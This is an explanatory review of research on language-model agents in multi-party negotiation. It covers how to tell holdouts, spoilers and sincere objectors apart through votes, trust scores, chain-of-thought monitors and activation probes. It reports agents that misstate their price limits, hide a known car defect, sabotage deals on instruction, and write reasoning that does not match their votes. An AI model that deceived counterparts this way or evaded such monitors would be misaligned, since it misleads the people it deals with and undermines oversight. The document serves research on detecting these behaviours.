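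A better measure might use the version of the 120-point example with a hidden fallback. An experimenter can give C the low fallback and compare how often it refuses 40 when that offer is final with how often it refuses 40 when a second offer may follow. In the equilibrium worked out earlier, C has no reason to refuse the final offer but refuses half the time when another may follow. A model that accepts final offers but often refuses the same offer when another can follow is holding out on its own initiative. One that refuses equally often in both cases is more likely to have misread its payoffs or to be refusing because of the split itself.

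## What happens when one agent is told to be greedy or to prevent a deal?

Researchers can also study obstruction by instructing one agent to obstruct and comparing the results with games in which every agent wants a deal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) presents a negotiation game that allows this comparison, and Sarker and colleagues later adapted it for their own experiments.

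### Six parties and a sports complex

The game comes from a role-play exercise that Lawrence Susskind published in 1985 for teaching negotiation. A company that wants to build a sports complex on the coast negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, an environmental group, a workers' union, the governor, and neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists. The issues are the size of the grant, the location of the buildings, the effect on wildlife, compensation for the other cities, and hiring rules. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible packages.

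As in Sarker and colleagues' games, each party has secret scores, which here total at most 100, and a secret minimum. The company needs 55 points and cares most about the grant, while the environmental group cares only about location and wildlife. A package succeeds if the company, the ministry and at least three of the other four parties reach their minimums, so only the company and the ministry can block a deal alone.

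The company opens with its ideal package. Over the next 24 turns, the agents support earlier packages or propose new ones, and then the company names a final package. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software checks each party's score against its minimum instead of having the agents vote. A party that needs 50 points automatically accepts a package worth 51, even if it wants more. No agent can therefore hold out at the end, and all except the company can influence the result only through what they say and propose before the final package.

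In the standard version, Abdelnabi and colleagues told every agent to compromise and to prefer any deal above its minimum to no deal. They then changed the instructions of some agents without telling the others:

- A *greedy* agent tries to get as many points as possible but still wants a deal. It resembles a hard bargainer, although its instructions set no particular bar above its fallback.
- An *adversarial* agent gets more than 100 points if the talks fail, so no package can satisfy it. It is a spoiler, and its instructions are to divide the other parties by isolating one of them. In some games the researchers named this target, and in others the agent chose it.

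### What greed and sabotage did

The results below come from the 2024 version of *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. GPT-4 played every role, with 20 games per condition.

| Agents with changed instructions | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Environmental group is greedy | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| Company is greedy | 27% |
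| All six are greedy | 26% |
| Spoiler chooses its own target | 63% |
| Spoiler has a named target | 58% |

Greed did the most damage when the greedy agent was the company, which alone decides on the final package. A greedy company asks for so much that the package can't meet the others' minimums, much as Ali's proposers made offers that were bound to fail. Making the other five agents greedy as well lowered the success rate by only one more point.

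The effect of the spoiler is less certain. With 20 games per condition, a fall from 81% to 63% amounts to three or four games, which could be chance. Success also required more in the spoiler games. In the standard game, the company can leave any one of four parties dissatisfied and still succeed, but when one of those four is a spoiler that nothing can satisfy, the company has to satisfy all the others. All six parties reached their minimums in 33% of the standard games. If success there had required the same five parties as in the spoiler games, the rate would have been between 33% and 81%. The stricter requirement, rather than the spoiler's messages, could therefore explain some or all of the fall.

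The changed instructions also sometimes led the company to give a greedy agent more in its final package, at the expense of the other parties or itself. In one game, the company gave in to the environmental group's demand for measures to improve the habitat. This left the company with 49 points, six below its minimum. It was counting on a 10-point bonus for agreement by all six parties, and without that bonus the deal would fail. When two of the beneficiaries were greedy, the company's proposals tended to be slightly worse for the ministry, which could then veto the deal.

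A spoiler told to target a specific party lowered that party's average score in the company's proposals. It did best when its stated preferences matched those of the company and the ministry, because the three could then form a coalition against the target. In one game, the environmental group was the spoiler, and the company sided with it against giving the union any preference in hiring.

A spoiler without a named target was easier to notice. Some agents noted in their private reasoning that the environmental group's packages differed from everyone else's, and they often followed the majority instead. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that agents can detect an intruder. But the environmental group has unusual interests even when it is honest, so a sincere objector in that role could stand out too.

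Telling an agent to obstruct a deal also does not guarantee that it will do so competently. When GPT-3.5 played the spoiler, it was supposed to make proposals that raised its own score and lowered the target's, but its proposals did neither.

### What the reproduction confirmed

García and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-4o mini and several open models, mostly with ten games per condition. They confirmed that larger models generally do better and that the reasoning steps in the prompt affect the results. They also fixed software errors, including one that caused the original study to count 55 acceptable packages in the standard game instead of 77.

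They rejected the claim that the game measures communication and negotiation. To test it, they had the company propose a final package without hearing from any other party. GPT-4o mini succeeded 90% of the time on its own, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. The public description already reveals much of what the company needs to know, since it mentions, for example, that the environmental group is worried about dolphins and sea lions. (With a different prompt, the company succeeded only 30% of the time on its own and 70% with negotiation, so the messages are not always useless.)

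The reproduction also found that greed was harmful, but it found little effect from a spoiler:

| Type of game | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 70% | 100% |
| Greedy | 0% | 30% |
| Spoiler chooses its own target | 90% | 100% |
| Spoiler has a named target | 70% | 90% |

García and colleagues think the spoiler probably made little difference because the company took little notice of the other agents. Another possible reason is that the researchers measured success differently. Their results include spoiler games in which all six parties accepted the deal, which would be impossible if the spoiler needed more than 100 points. They therefore seem to have given the spoiler its ordinary minimum score, so the company could still leave one other party dissatisfied.

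In both studies, the spoiler can only talk and the company is free to ignore it, so neither study shows what a spoiler could do with a real vote, which it has in Sarker and colleagues' games.

### Groups that fail without a spoiler

Six GPT-4 agents that all wanted to compromise still failed to reach a deal in 19% of games, and three seemingly minor changes each lowered agreement more than the spoiler did. The success rate fell from 81% to 15% when Abdelnabi and colleagues told the agents to calculate their scores for earlier packages and draft several candidates before choosing one. It fell to 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company, and to 30% when the researchers raised the parties' minimums so that only 17 packages were acceptable by the original count.

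The number of parties mattered too. GPT-4 agents satisfied everyone in 90% of three-party games, but in only 33% of six-party games.

Some failures in these games may come from conflicting interests. The number game of Berdoz and colleagues has no such conflict, because no agent has a preference about which number the group chooses. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number, gives a public reason and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

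Without spoilers, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

A principal who warns an agent about possible spoilers may make a deal less likely even when there are none. In runs with no malicious agents, Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when its instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, and 75.4% of the time when they did not. It also took about twice as long with the warning. Some of the difference may come from reassurance, because the instructions without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest.

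Berdoz and colleagues added one to four spoilers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one spoiler sharply reduced agreement. Most of the failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. The spoilers could not have caused the timeouts by voting alone, because the eight honest agents always made up at least two thirds of the group, which was enough to end the game themselves. The spoilers must have kept the honest agents from converging or from recognising that they had converged. But groups without spoilers often timed out too, so a timeout does not show that a spoiler was present. The study covers only one spoiling strategy and two fairly small models from the same family.

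### What classical algorithms recover

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name *Byzantine agreement*, where a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all. If everyone can communicate with everyone else, an algorithm can guarantee agreement among the honest participants as long as

N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the total number of participants and B is the number of Byzantine ones. With 15 honest participants, this holds for up to seven Byzantine ones.

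In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether language-model agents reach agreement within this limit. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent saw only the previous round's proposals. Without spoilers, they succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. With two spoilers, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80%. With six, it was zero, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

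These failures don't contradict the theorem, which says only that a suitable algorithm exists. A group of agents won't necessarily behave like one, so Anand and Pappas added part of a classical algorithm. Before an agent sees the proposals, a filter removes the B lowest and the B highest. Suppose there are two spoilers and the proposals are 1, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24 and 49. The filter removes 1, 20, 24 and 49, and the agent sees only 21, 22, 22 and 23.

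With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run. It also worked when Anand and Pappas set it for too many spoilers. When it was set for six and there were none, agreement rose from 60% to 100%, which suggests that much of the problem was the agents' own difficulty in converging. However, most of these rates come from only ten runs each, and the spoilers proposed extreme numbers, which are easier to filter out. The filter could miss a spoiler that stayed within the honest agents' range. It also helped little in a second network, where agents communicated only with their neighbours but usually agreed without it.

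Discarding extreme proposals is harmless when nobody cares about the result, but in a negotiation, an extreme demand may come from a party that cannot accept less. If A and B ignored the highest demand in the 120-point example, they would ignore C's request for 60 whether C's fallback was 20 or 50. They might reach agreement more often, but a sincere objector would be worse off.

### What a failed negotiation reveals

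Because groups so often fail on their own, a breakdown is weak evidence of a spoiler. Let *p* be the probability that a group contains a spoiler before the talks begin, *s* the failure rate with a spoiler and *f* the failure rate without one. After a failure, the probability that the group contains a spoiler is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In Abdelnabi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 groups failed in 37% of games with a spoiler that chose its own target and in 19% of games without one. Suppose one group in ten contains such a spoiler. Taken at face value, these rates imply that a group that fails has only an 18% chance of containing one.

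A more effective spoiler would make failure stronger evidence that a spoiler was present, but only up to a point. The table shows the probability of a spoiler after one failure, again starting from 10%, if a spoiler *always* prevented agreement.

| Agents | Failure rate without a spoiler | Highest probability of a spoiler after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, six-party negotiation | 19% | 37% |
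| Qwen3-14B, no warning about spoilers | 25% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning | 41% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 12% |

For Qwen3-8B, a breakdown is almost no evidence of a spoiler, because these groups usually fail without one. If a group almost never failed without a spoiler, as with the filter in Anand and Pappas's experiment, a single failure would be much stronger evidence.

A failed negotiation is even less useful for telling a spoiler from a greedy agent that wants a deal. GPT-4's games failed 43% of the time when the environmental group was greedy, slightly more often than with either kind of spoiler, and 73% of the time when the company was greedy.

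Most of these figures come from small or older models, and newer models may be more reliable. But models still differ widely. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline games, agreement rates ranged from 41.5% to 99.5%, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Interpreting a breakdown therefore requires knowing how often the same model fails to reach a deal under similar instructions and with similar fallbacks.

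Repeated failures are also weaker evidence of a spoiler than they would be if each negotiation were independent. In the GPT-4 example, three independent failures in a row would raise the probability of a spoiler from 10% to 45%. But a weak model, a poor prompt or a narrow range of acceptable packages can cause the same group to fail every time, even without a spoiler.

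## Can votes, offers and explanations show why an agent refuses?

A failed negotiation is weak evidence of anyone's motive, but the parties usually know who proposed each package, who voted against it and what reason each party gave. They can also choose their next offer so that C's answer will be informative about its motive.

### An offer as a test

Suppose that A and B have offered C 40 of the 120 points. They think there is a 20% chance that C is a holdout with a fallback of 20 and an 80% chance that it is a sincere objector with a fallback of 50. If both would refuse 40, C's refusal teaches A and B nothing, and the chances are still 20% and 80%. (If some holdouts would accept 40, a refusal even makes C look more sincere, which is what makes imitation worthwhile.)

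C now claims that its fallback is 50, and A and B offer 55. If the claim is true, C gains 5 by accepting, but it may refuse by mistake or because it considers 60 fair. If the claim is false, C gains 35 by accepting, but it may refuse because it expects to get 60. Suppose that sincere objectors refuse 55 in 10% of cases and holdouts in 60%. Among 100 parties like C, 80 are sincere objectors, of whom 8 refuse, and 20 are holdouts, of whom 12 refuse. Holdouts account for 12 of the 20 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability that C is a holdout from 20% to 60%. The earlier formula for a spoiler after a failed negotiation gives the same result if refusal rates replace failure rates.

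How much A and B learn from a refusal depends on the ratio of the two refusal rates, which is six here. If sincere objectors refused 30% of the time, perhaps because the model often misreads its payoffs, the ratio would be two and the probability would rise only to 33%. With the ratio of six, a second refusal of 55 would raise the probability from 60% to 90%, but only if the two refusals were independent. A sincere objector that misreads its payoffs or insists on 60 is likely to refuse both times.

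If C accepts, the probability that it is a holdout falls to 10%, since 8 holdouts and 72 sincere objectors would accept. But each of those eight holdouts would receive 55, which is 15 more than the offer it turned down, so A and B would be paying some of the holdouts they were trying to identify.

C is also holding out if it deliberately refuses 55 to get more, whatever its fallback is, because it would gain from 55 even if its fallback were really 50. But C can be a sincere objector at 40 and a holdout at 55. A and B want to know whether C's refusal of 40 was sincere, and its refusal of 55 is only indirect evidence about that.

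A holdout that foresees the test can defeat it by claiming a higher fallback at the start. If C hopes for 60, it can claim a fallback of 58. Refusing 55 is then consistent with the claim, and A and B would have to offer at least 59 to test it, which is nearly all C hoped for. C can exaggerate only so far, because A and B do better without a deal if C gets more than 80.

This incentive to misstate one's position also appears in older work on automated negotiation. In an example from *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, two agents rearranging blocks must split eight operations. Reaching its goal is worth 3 operations to one agent and 6 to the other, so the surplus is 1, and an equal split gives each a gain of one half. If the second agent claimed its goal was worth only slightly more than 5, the surplus would appear to be almost zero. The second agent would then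 do about 5 operations on average instead of 5.5, nearly doubling its real gain. If it claimed less than 5, there would be no deal.

A sincere objector has the same incentive to exaggerate. If C's real fallback is 50, it might claim 58 to get 60. Catching C in a false claim would therefore not prove that it refused 40 for strategic reasons.

### Explanations that the others cannot check

Language models do make misleading claims of this kind. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a judge model that saw both sides' price limits rated how honest agents were about their own limit. On its scale from 0 to 4, a score of 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting.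 When each side knew only its own limit, the agents were more sceptical but still scored below 2 for honesty.

The judge could recognise a misleading claim because it had access to the truth. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language-model negotiators, similarly gives its lie judge both sides' private instructions, so the judge can compare a claimed fallback with the real one. A and B can't make that comparison because they have only C's statements.

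Two conversations in *Who Should Know What?* illustrate the difference. In the first, two GPT-5.1 agents traded goods, and both knew exactly what the goods were worth to each side. One agent described a counter-offer as "more balanced", although it raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. In the second, each side knew only its own value. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25 as "below my cost", and the GPT-5.1 buyer concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25.

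### Suspicious patterns with innocent explanations

The other parties can also look for patterns over several rounds, such as the kind of *counter-offer* a party makes. A sincere objector should be able to name a package that it would accept and that would leave the others better off, as the vetoing representative in Ali's games had done before the vote. A spoiler has more reason to propose packages that others will reject, but an honest agent may also do this because it misjudges what the others want. A holdout can also make a workable counter-offer, since A and B still gain 10 each when C asks for 60.

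Counter-offers are better evidence of what a party wants than of how little it would accept. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) has a language model read the talks and record signs of each party's preferences, such as which issue matters to it or which of two options it prefers. This can help A and B find a package that C likes, but it may not show whether C is a holdout or a sincere objector, because the two may have the same priorities and differ only in their fallbacks.

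Offers are more informative when few agents make misleading ones. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, when buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6, so a seller could often have guessed a buyer's demand from that offer. If more high-demand buyers learned to imitate low-demand ones, a small first order would be weaker evidence of low demand.

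*Demands that rise after a concession* are another warning sign. If C asks for 60, gets it and then asks for 70, it may be a greedy holdout or a spoiler looking for a new objection. But C may also have received a better outside offer or new instructions from its principal. In a deal with several issues, A and B may have met C's demand on one issue but made the package worse for C on another.

A party may also demand more because its bargaining position has improved. In *Who Should Know What?*, GPT-5.1 sometimes made the last offer of a negotiation, which the other side could only accept or reject. When the two sides knew each other's values, GPT-5.1 raised its demand in 13 of 17 such offers, even though it had no hidden fallback to protect.

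A third pattern is *votes that contradict stated priorities*. Suppose a ministry says that budget matters most and then rejects a package with the budget it asked for. It may want no deal, as the others may suspect, but it may also find the package unacceptable on other issues, have given an incomplete public reason, or have voted by mistake. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making prices in 13 of 180 negotiations where it did not know the other side's exact value. In 11 of those 13 cases, it wrote in its own reasoning that it should reject the offer. A confident explanation also doesn't show that an agent has calculated correctly. Liang and Xu found that agents used confident strategic language while accepting contracts that lost them money.

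*Persistent refusal* can be sincere too. In a debate from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), one agent refused at every turn to endorse a bill because it thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. It gave the same answer in public and off the record. The example comes from a debate, so it doesn't show how often persistent refusals in bargaining are sincere.

### Twenty games with a hidden spoiler

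In a single negotiation, any of these patterns could be an accident, but parties that meet repeatedly can look for behaviour that recurs. Sarker and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can learn from repeated negotiations. In their framework, TASMAN, the same five parties negotiate 20 different projects one after another under the all-but-one rule. One project is a permit scheme for kerbside freight hubs. The parties are a logistics company, the city's transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board.

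In the main version, the company and the transport department are hard bargainers, the privacy group and the guild are general agents, and the safety board is the spoiler. In a second version, only the company is a hard bargainer. Sarker and colleagues call the four parties that want a deal "honest". Each game has 1,024 possible packages, of which between 7 and 10 clear all four honest parties' thresholds. These parties can pass any of those 7 to 10 packages without the spoiler.

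As in the sports-complex game, no package can satisfy the spoiler. Its instructions state that a party seen as a constant blocker loses influence. They also state that its vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so it can vote with the majority the rest of the time and look cooperative.

Each game lasts at most 15 rounds, which gives every party up to three turns to propose. The parties keep their identities from game to game, but the agents do not see the records of earlier games. Each agent carries forward only a private trust score for each of the others, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each game, every honest agent reads the complete public record and updates its scores.

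Sarker and colleagues ran the series ten times under each condition, usually with one model playing all five parties. They focused on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning turned on. The other models either reached agreement in more than 90% of games without any trust scores or often accepted packages below their own thresholds. Google and xAI have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

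### Three ways to score trust

The first method adapts the *beta reputation system*, an established way of turning good and bad experiences into a score. The agent counts positive and negative events for each of the other parties, and ordinary software computes the trust score as

(P + 1) / (P + N + 2)

where P and N are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. After each game, the software reduces the old evidence by 10% and adds one new unit, divided between P and N in proportion to the events. If a party has three positive events and one negative event in the first game, P is 0.75, N is 0.25 and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

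A party earns a positive event if, for example, it accepts an offer that meets its own stated conditions. It earns a negative event if it demands an option, rejects a package containing that option in favour of something else, and then demands the option again. Firmness, refusals and unmet demands do not count against a party by themselves. This protects consistent holdouts as well as sincere objectors. If C refuses 40, says it will accept 60 and then does so, it earns a positive event.

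In the second method, the agent follows a *rubric*. It rates five aspects of each party's behaviour from 0 to 1 and combines them into an obstruction score:

Obstruction = w₁B + w₂(1 − S) + w₃O + w₄T + w₅F

- *B* (blame) looks at proposals on which the party voted and that failed with exactly two rejections, so that either rejecter could have saved them. It is the share of these that the party rejected.
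- *S* (support) is the average share of the other parties that accepted its proposals.
- *O* (outlier rejections) is the share of its votes in which it rejected a package that at most one other party rejected.
- *T* (targeted failures) is the share of its own proposals that failed with exactly two rejections.
- *F* (inconsistency) is the share of its votes that contradict its public reasons or known priorities.

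The agent chooses the weights w₁ to w₅, which add up to 1 and must be the same for every party it rates. The new trust score is 70% of the old score plus 30% of (1 − obstruction).

For example, a party votes on 12 proposals. Eight of them fail with exactly two rejections, and the party is one of the two rejecters in six cases, so B is 0.75. The same six refusals make O 0.5. One of the party's own three proposals fails with exactly two rejections, so T is 0.33. On average, a quarter of the other parties accept its proposals, so S is 0.25. If three of its 12 votes look inconsistent, F is 0.25. With equal weights, its obstruction score is 0.52, and its trust score drops only from 0.5 to 0.495 even though it helped defeat six proposals.

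A sincere objector and a spoiler with the same record of votes and proposals would get the same values for B, S, O and T. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not reveal intent. For example, a high T may come from a spoiler that designs packages to fall one vote short, or from an honest party that misjudges the others. Only F depends on a party's reasons, and the agent has to judge those reasons without knowing the party's scores or threshold.

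With the third, *free-form* method, the agent chooses its own criteria, rates each party directly, and then updates the trust score with the same 70/30 formula. Gemini and Grok reported giving 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. These self-reports may not describe what determined the scores. If they do, a sincere objector could lose trust because it has little room to compromise.

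### How well the scores identified the spoiler

Sarker and colleagues count the spoiler as detected when an honest agent trusts it less than each of the other three honest parties. A random ranking would place the spoiler last a quarter of the time. By the fifth game of the main version, agents detected the spoiler in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method.

The best method for detecting the spoiler depended on the model. Gemini detected it in about 98% of assessments with free-form scoring but only 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok did better with the rubric (95.5% to 97.4%) than with free-form scoring (75% to 89%). The beta reputation system was the most consistent, with detection rates between 89.5% and 95.4% across the two models.

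Some models made more mistakes. With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the spoiler in about 10% of comparisons. GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning switched off did so in 24.4% when it used the rubric without further guidance. Still without reasoning, but with free-form scoring and guidance, it detected the spoiler in only 47.5% of assessments. With reasoning switched on, its detection rates were above 92%.

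Agents sometimes distrusted holdouts. Sarker and colleagues examined votes in which an agent's trust in the proposer was below 0.45. In most conditions, most of these votes were on the spoiler's proposals. But when Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% were, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers.

Agents with different roles also judged the same spoiler differently. When Grok used free-form scoring and had guidance on using trust, hard bargainers gave the spoiler an average score of 0.56, while general agents gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often interpreted steady refusal as a sign that the spoiler was predictable and reliable, whereas general agents interpreted it as unwillingness to cooperate. The gap was much smaller with the rubric and the beta reputation system, which give every agent the same definition of trustworthy behaviour. (The same party always had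 the same role, so its identity may explain part of the gap.)

The scores might also reinforce an early mistake. Agents were less likely to vote for proposals from parties they distrusted, and the rubric counts low support for a party's proposals as evidence of obstruction. A sincere objector that lost the other agents' trust in the first few games could therefore win less support later, which would lower its score again. Sarker and colleagues did not test for this.

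High detection rates also do not show that agents can tell whether a spoiler is present. Every game had exactly one spoiler, and agents only had to give it the lowest score. In a group without a spoiler, some party would usually come last, and the study does not measure how often agents would treat that party as a spoiler. With the beta reputation system, honest parties' average scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the spoiler's was between 0.42 and 0.51. The spoiler's score was close to the starting value, so a newcomer with no record would have looked much like the spoiler.

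The result also depends on the spoiler's skill. When Sarker and colleagues combined the two models, agents detected a Gemini spoiler in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments and a Grok spoiler in 89.2% to 96.0%. These spoilers followed fixed instructions, but one that knew how the other agents scored trust could presumably adapt its votes and explanations.

### Knowing who the spoiler is and using it

Trust scores alone did little to increase agreement. In one set of conditions, agents saw only their scores and a definition of trust. In another, they also had guidance on how to use the scores. They were told to settle for an acceptable package if parties they trusted supported it. They were also told that two rejections block a deal, so a proposer who expects the spoiler to refuse has to satisfy everyone else. The ranges in the table cover the three scoring methods.

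| Model and number of hard bargainers | Agreement without trust scores | With scores only | With scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok, two | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

None of the increases with trust scores alone was statistically significant. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points over the rate without trust scores. Gemini usually identified the spoiler at least as well as Grok but benefited much less.

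The guidance helped only when the trust scores contained information about the parties. Sarker and colleagues tested it with uninformative scores, because it could have helped merely by encouraging agents to compromise. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement was lower than without trust scores in three of the four model and group combinations. Random scores made no significant difference.

In a further test, Grok agents received the scores that had formed without guidance, and guidance on how to use them. In the games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points over having the scores alone, so the agents already had useful information that they had failed to use. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the *trust–agreement gap*, the difference between a model's actual agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores under the best possible instructions.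 They tried only one set of instructions, so the measured increase is a minimum estimate of the gap. Cosentino and colleagues found something similar in their car negotiations, where sellers knew what the buyer wanted but did not use that knowledge to bargain.

### Near misses

In many of the failed games, an honest party proposed a package that cleared all four honest thresholds, but one hard bargainer and the spoiler both rejected it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's.

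In the freight-hub game, for example, the logistics company gets 62 points if there is no deal. Its favourite option on noise and emissions is fixed rules, worth 44 points, while a periodic review is worth 27. A package with the review and the company's favourite options on every other issue would give it 83. Suppose the company rejects this package in the hope of getting 100. If only the company refuses, the other parties can adopt the package without it. If the spoiler also refuses, the package fails, and unless a later one passes, the company ends up with 21 points fewer than the package offered. If the choice were between 83 now and a gamble on either 100 or no deal, the company would need better than a 55% chance of getting 100 to justify refusing.

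In the games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores, the hard bargainers rejected 72.3% of the packages that cleared their thresholds when Gemini played every role, and 80.9% when Grok did. Honest parties proposed packages that all four of them could have accepted, but only 9% of these passed with Gemini and 11% with Grok.

The hard bargainer that cast the deciding vote had usually identified the spoiler. But Sarker and colleagues report that in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise that the spoiler's refusal made its own vote decisive. If it expected the spoiler to reject every package, it should have realised that the all-but-one rule required the other four parties to agree. Some agents instead reasoned that the package would fail anyway.

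In the public record of a near miss, two parties each cast a deciding vote against the same package, and both may explain that it neglects their priorities. The rubric's blame score treats their votes alike, even though one party is a hard bargainer who wants a better deal and the other is a spoiler who wants no deal. The hard bargainer's vote can therefore help the spoiler block the package and make the spoiler's obstruction harder to recognise.

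### Holdouts counted as honest

Sarker and colleagues test whether agents can tell a spoiler from parties that want a deal. A hard bargainer that refuses 83 points because it hopes for 100 is a holdout, but they count it as honest. An agent succeeds at the task if it gives this holdout a high trust score and the spoiler a low one. Detection rates above 90% are therefore no evidence that agents can tell holdouts from sincere objectors.

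A holdout is probably harder to tell apart from a sincere objector than from a spoiler. Nothing can satisfy a spoiler, so when the others meet its demands, it has to accept a deal it does not want or find a new objection. A holdout and a sincere objector can both state their terms, stick to them and vote yes when they get them. They may leave identical records and differ only in their fallbacks.

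The honest parties in these games refuse sincerely whenever they reject a package below their thresholds. But the agents give each party only one trust score for a whole game and are not asked to explain individual refusals. No known published experiment tests whether language-model agents can tell a holdout from a sincere objector by their votes, offers and explanations.

Records like those from TASMAN would be a good starting point because they contain every vote and the public reason for it, and the researchers know what each package was worth to each party. The researchers could select refusals of packages above and below the refusing party's threshold, hide the private scores, and ask another agent to classify each refusal as strategic or sincere. They would need to report both how many holdouts the agent recognised and how many sincere objectors it wrongly accused, because an agent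 that called every refusal strategic would recognise every holdout.

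## Do an agent's private reasoning, internal activations or instructions reveal its motive?

The other parties to a negotiation normally don't see C's prompt or private reasoning, as in the setup of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). But a developer, an auditor or the platform hosting the talks may have access to both, and to the model's internal computations.

An auditor can answer part of the question from the prompt alone. If the prompt gives C's fallback as 20, C would have gained by accepting 40, and its refusal was not a sincere objection. But C may still have misread its payoffs or disliked the unequal split, so the auditor needs evidence that C refused in order to get more before calling it a holdout.

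### What an agent writes before it votes

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose C writes that 40 is 20 more than its fallback, but that A and B will probably offer 60 if it refuses. That is a plan to hold out, and A and B would not see it. In *Who Should Know What?*, the seller that rejected a price of 25 as "below my cost" had noted in its private reasoning that it would gain at that price. Liang and Xu also found buyers that described terms as barely acceptable when their reasoning showed a substantial profit, although a language model labeled these cases and nobody validated the labels.

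Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested whether a third agent could make this comparison during the talks. A seller offered a used car for $12,600 and knew that its transmission was failing, which would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small model read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer when the seller appeared to be hiding something. The researchers checked 60 of these warnings and judged 50 correct. The share judged correct was 65% for the smallest seller model, which sometimes confused its role with the buyer's, and 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. They did not check the messages that produced no warning, so the number of missed deceptions is unknown.

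In one pairing of models, the warnings raised the share of talks that ended without a sale from about 8% to 41%. When the seller also knew about the monitor, the share rose to 56%, but the number of warnings hardly changed (109 per 100 negotiations, compared with 103), so the seller had not become more open. Because the seller's prompt had told it to hide the defect, the experiment shows that a monitor can recognise concealment an agent was told to carry out, but not how often an agent would write down a plan of its own to hide something.

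Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again after reading that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The same check would suit the holdout test proposed earlier. If C accepts 40 as a final offer but refuses it when another offer may follow, faithful reasoning should mention the chance of a better offer.

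*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier set of tests that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models that do not reason before answering. But those tests used only one type of hint, and other work found that models can leave key factors out of their reasoning, to an extent that varies sharply between model families. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so an omission does not prove that a model is hiding something. Its experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters.

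An agent's reasoning might help an auditor identify holdouts even if it describes the model's computation poorly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether reasoning is faithful and whether it helps a monitor detect a particular behaviour are separate questions. In one of their case studies, a monitor distinguished answers that had changed after a hint from answers that had not, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause of the change. Someone would still have to test whether reasoning helps to identify holdouts, using refusals whose motive is known.

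A written plan to refuse a good offer is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Even a clear plan may not match the vote, as when Claude Sonnet 5 agents wrote that they should reject loss-making prices and then tried to accept them. Questioning the agent afterwards is no more dependable. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), models acknowledged between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their false claims when asked.

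### How a probe reads activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. To train one, researchers collect honest and deceptive messages, record the activations *h* at a chosen point in each, such as the last word, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

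P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

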